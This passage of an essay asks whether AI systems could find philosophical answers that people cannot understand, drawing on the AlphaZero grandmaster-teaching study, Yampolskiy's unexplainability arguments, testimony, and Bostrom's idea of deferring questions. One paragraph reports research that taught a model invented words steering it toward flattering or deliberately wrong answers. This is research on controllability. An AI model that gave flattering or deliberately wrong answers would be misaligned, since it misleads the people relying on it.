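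AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, and before it moves it compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a pattern that was at least as strong in the positions along the continuation AlphaZero chose as in those along continuations it rejected. If *z*⁺ is the list for a position in the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ is the list for the matching position in a rejected one, the pattern is a list *v* such that

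*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Many lists pass this test, so the researchers took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out anything irrelevant. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

They then kept only the patterns that were both teachable and new, about 1.7 per cent of the original set. To check that a pattern was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the pattern, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Only 2.4 per cent of the patterns passed. To check that a pattern was new, they tested whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining patterns.

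The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain |
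|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 points |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but its own counts make it 9. The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

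In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero, playing White, first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally learn not to do. White came out ahead because the advanced pawn had exposed Black's king. White would have been losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

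The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have learned to look for strange moves. They think world champions are less likely than most people to have picked up this habit from the practice, because champions look for unobvious moves all the time.

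The study suggests that a machine can find ideas that the best human experts have missed but can learn. It is less useful for understanding closure, because the researchers selected ideas that were easy to teach, and we do not know whether AlphaZero has others that nobody could learn. The ideas they taught also seem to combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so they don't require a concept as foreign as P is supposed to be.

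The players also learned to find moves without learning to say what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what two of their puzzles for the same concept have in common. That matters little in chess, where players can win by finding the right moves. But a philosopher who could correctly identify free choices and not say what made them free would have only part of what we want.

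Some of what makes a chess program strong may be harder to teach to people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early stages of processing, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the later stages, which contribute more to the network's strength. People might still be able to learn whatever replaces the human ideas, but they would have no name for it at first.

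### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so we need new words for the concepts that only machines have. Chess players can discuss a game efficiently because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". If we call a machine's concept by the nearest human word, we may overlook how it differs from ours.

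Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that we may be able to describe any new concept in words we already have, but they think the descriptions would often be too long to use. They give the example of having to describe a house every time we want to mention one. Having a short word also lets us combine it with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

They recognise that people can have a word for something without understanding it. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they say that a new concept has to be one the learner could master with help but not alone. This is why the chess study used world champions.

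If a concept is closed to us, a word for it would be only a label. But we might come to understand an idea out of reach today after learning several others. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine that aliens arrive who already know everything we hope to discover. They expect that we would learn it from them in stages, which might take generations. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests how a machine could help, by tracking what each person already understands and adapting its explanations to them.

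Researchers have tested new words mainly in the other direction, by teaching them to machines. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small language model seven invented words for kinds of answer, such as flattering or deliberately wrong ones. They asked the model what each word meant and tested each description by using it in place of the word. On average, the invented words moved the model's answers 92 per cent of the way from its usual style to the style of the examples used to teach the words, and the model's own descriptions moved them 83 per cent of the way.

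A model can sometimes give a working description, in ordinary English, of what it has learned. But a description can work on machines without making sense to people. The same model produced the odd synonym "lack" for a word meaning one-sentence answers, and that synonym cut a different model's typical reply from 37 sentences to 4. People also already had the seven concepts, so the experiment does not show that a model could explain a concept people did not have.

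*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) finds that when language models explain the moves of chess programs, they often mention superficial features of the position instead of ideas a player could reuse. The paper proposes a method for finding reusable ideas and stating them in plain language, and judges an idea by how well it separates good positions from bad ones. It does not test whether the chess program used the idea. This might not matter in philosophy, since we want to know why a theory is true, not how the machine came up with it.

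We would also need to know whether people had understood a machine's explanation or only felt that they had. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a demanding standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie: a machine should teach people what it has found well enough that their performance measurably improves. The grandmasters came close to meeting this standard. People who understood a theory of consciousness might get better at using a brain scan to predict what a patient feels. It is much harder to say what understanding free will should make people better at.

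### Are some explanations too hard for any human?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI systems will make some decisions they cannot explain accurately. He also argues that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations these systems do give.

An explanation has to leave things out. Suppose a system uses a hundred facts about someone to decide whether to give them a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is not fully accurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. But nobody learns much from an explanation that lists all hundred and how the system weighed them.

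Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compressing information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. So no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter version, and the same is true for any length. He infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than a full description of the system and its data.

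His third argument is that courses in mathematics and physics require a certain level of intelligence, and he expects some concepts to require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever had. He thinks a scientist could explain quantum physics to a severely disabled four-year-old more easily than a superintelligence could explain some of its decisions to the smartest human.

The first two arguments depend on Yampolskiy's very strict standard, which requires an explanation to be 100 per cent accurate and people to understand it completely. Hardly any good explanation would meet it. An engineer can explain why a bridge fell down without describing every bolt, and leaving most of them out makes the explanation better. The compression result shows only that some strings, those with no pattern to exploit, can't be shortened. Much of the world does have patterns, which is why a few equations can describe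 the orbits of all the planets.

Both arguments are also about explaining how a system reached a decision. A machine could give us a clear theory of consciousness even if nobody could follow the billions of calculations that led to it, just as we can understand Einstein's theory without knowing what his brain cells were doing.

The argument from IQ is weaker still. An IQ score measures how someone compares with other people, not how hard a concept they can understand. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and we would expect about one person in 10²³ to score that high. The absence of such people follows from how the scale works, so it isn't evidence of a barrier to understanding. Yampolskiy also concedes that understanding something takes less intelligence than creating it, though he thinks both could be beyond us.

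His claim that some explanations may be too long for anyone to survey is more plausible. It gives us a reason to expect that people will not understand everything machines discover, but it gives us no reason to expect that this will include the answers to philosophical questions.

### What we can learn by being told

If we can't understand an answer, we might still be able to accept it on trust. Much of what we know comes from other people. You know when you were born because someone told you, and most people who know that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion couldn't prove it. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. Many think it requires only a reliable source and no good reason to doubt that source, though others say we also need positive evidence that the source is reliable.

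What we could learn from a machine's testimony depends on whether we understand it. If a reliable machine says that lobsters feel pain, we can come to know that lobsters feel pain. But suppose it says that the brain produces consciousness through "glorp", a concept we cannot grasp. We would know that the sentence was true without understanding its claim about the brain, like someone who speaks no Hungarian and learns from a trustworthy friend that a certain Hungarian sentence is true.

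Testimony works best for questions with a yes or no answer and badly for questions about how something is possible, which are also the questions most likely to be closed to us.

Many philosophers think that accepting an answer on trust defeats the purpose of asking the question, even when we understand the answer. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking about the reasons. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she cannot explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to eating oysters.

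Eleanor's belief may seem odd only because we doubt that anyone is an expert on ethics, and a machine with an excellent record might remove that doubt. She could ask it about oysters and every other case that came up. But even if its answers were always right, she still wouldn't see what the cases had in common, and she would be no closer to knowing what makes an action wrong.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) favours AI systems that can explain their discoveries, but considers the possibility that they will use new mathematics they can explain only to each other. Trying to make people understand it might then slow progress. That would be a good reason not to wait for people to understand a new medicine, which works whether or not the patient understands it. But an explanation of free will that only machines understood would leave people as puzzled as before.

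*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) notes that we trust a chess program's moves because it wins, not because we understand them. Philosophy has no equivalent of winning, so we would have to trust a philosophical machine on weaker evidence of its reliability.

### When a verdict would be enough

Some philosophical questions, such as which beings are conscious, matter because of what we would do about the answer. If shrimp can suffer, people cause enormous suffering by farming them, and this would be worth knowing even if we never learned how a shrimp's brain produces pain. It would also be worth knowing whether unresponsive patients and AI systems are conscious, even if we couldn't understand why.

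The verdict need not be certain to be useful. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that shrimps feel pain, and a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever the true answer is, says that they do. The chance should then rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent,

which would be enough to justify killing them more humanely. The hard part is finding out that the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, since we have no list of known answers to test it on.

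A verdict on free will would be harder to use. If a machine said that nobody chooses freely, we might punish people only to protect others, and no longer because we think they deserve it. But philosophers disagree about what "free" means, so we would need to know which meaning the machine meant. Once it explained that, we would probably want its reasons too.

A verdict can also help people look for the reasons themselves. Since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, nobody needs to try to refute it, and mathematicians can search the proof for ideas. If we had good grounds to believe a machine's verdict that the concept of free will is incoherent, philosophers could concentrate on finding the contradiction.

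### Leaving philosophy to more capable successors

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that if better thinkers are on the way, perhaps philosophers should leave some questions to them. He argues that someone who makes a discovery usually just makes it available sooner than it would otherwise have been. If a philosopher solves a problem in 2030 that a machine would have solved in 2040, the world gets the answer only ten years earlier, and people have already waited two thousand years for some of these answers.

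Bostrom therefore suggests postponing work on some of the eternal questions and trying instead to increase the chance that we will have competent successors, who could be machines or people with enhanced intelligence. He calls this a strategy of "deferred gratification".

One objection is that we need philosophy to get good successors. Their builders have to decide what values to give them and whether it would be wrong to switch them off. If Wei Dai is right, we also need to understand philosophical reasoning much better before we can tell whether a machine is good at it. Bostrom can accept this, because he proposes to postpone only questions that are not urgent. But this leaves fewer questions to postpone than one might expect, and we probably can't postpone the question of consciousness.

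Another objection is that people who want to understand something will not be satisfied when someone else understands it. This counts against Bostrom less than it seems to, because if people can learn the answer, our successors could teach it to us later and we would have lost only time, and if the answer is closed to us, we won't understand it whether we wait or not.

The objection is stronger if the value of philosophy is partly in doing it. Kempes and Krakauer point out in Nautilus that more people play chess now than ever, although machines have long been better at it, and that nobody thinks fast cars make running a marathon pointless. People might similarly go on thinking about free will after a machine had settled the question. But the comparison with running is imperfect, because many philosophers want to find out the answer, and marathon runners are not trying to find anything out.

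Waiting for answers could also make people worse at judging them. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can persuade people without being valid, and that a society with fewer trained mathematicians would have fewer people able to notice when a proof is incomplete or answers the wrong question. Philosophers have no proof checker, so getting out of practice would hurt them more than mathematicians. A generation that hadn't worked on the old questions might accept the first impressive answer a machine gave it.
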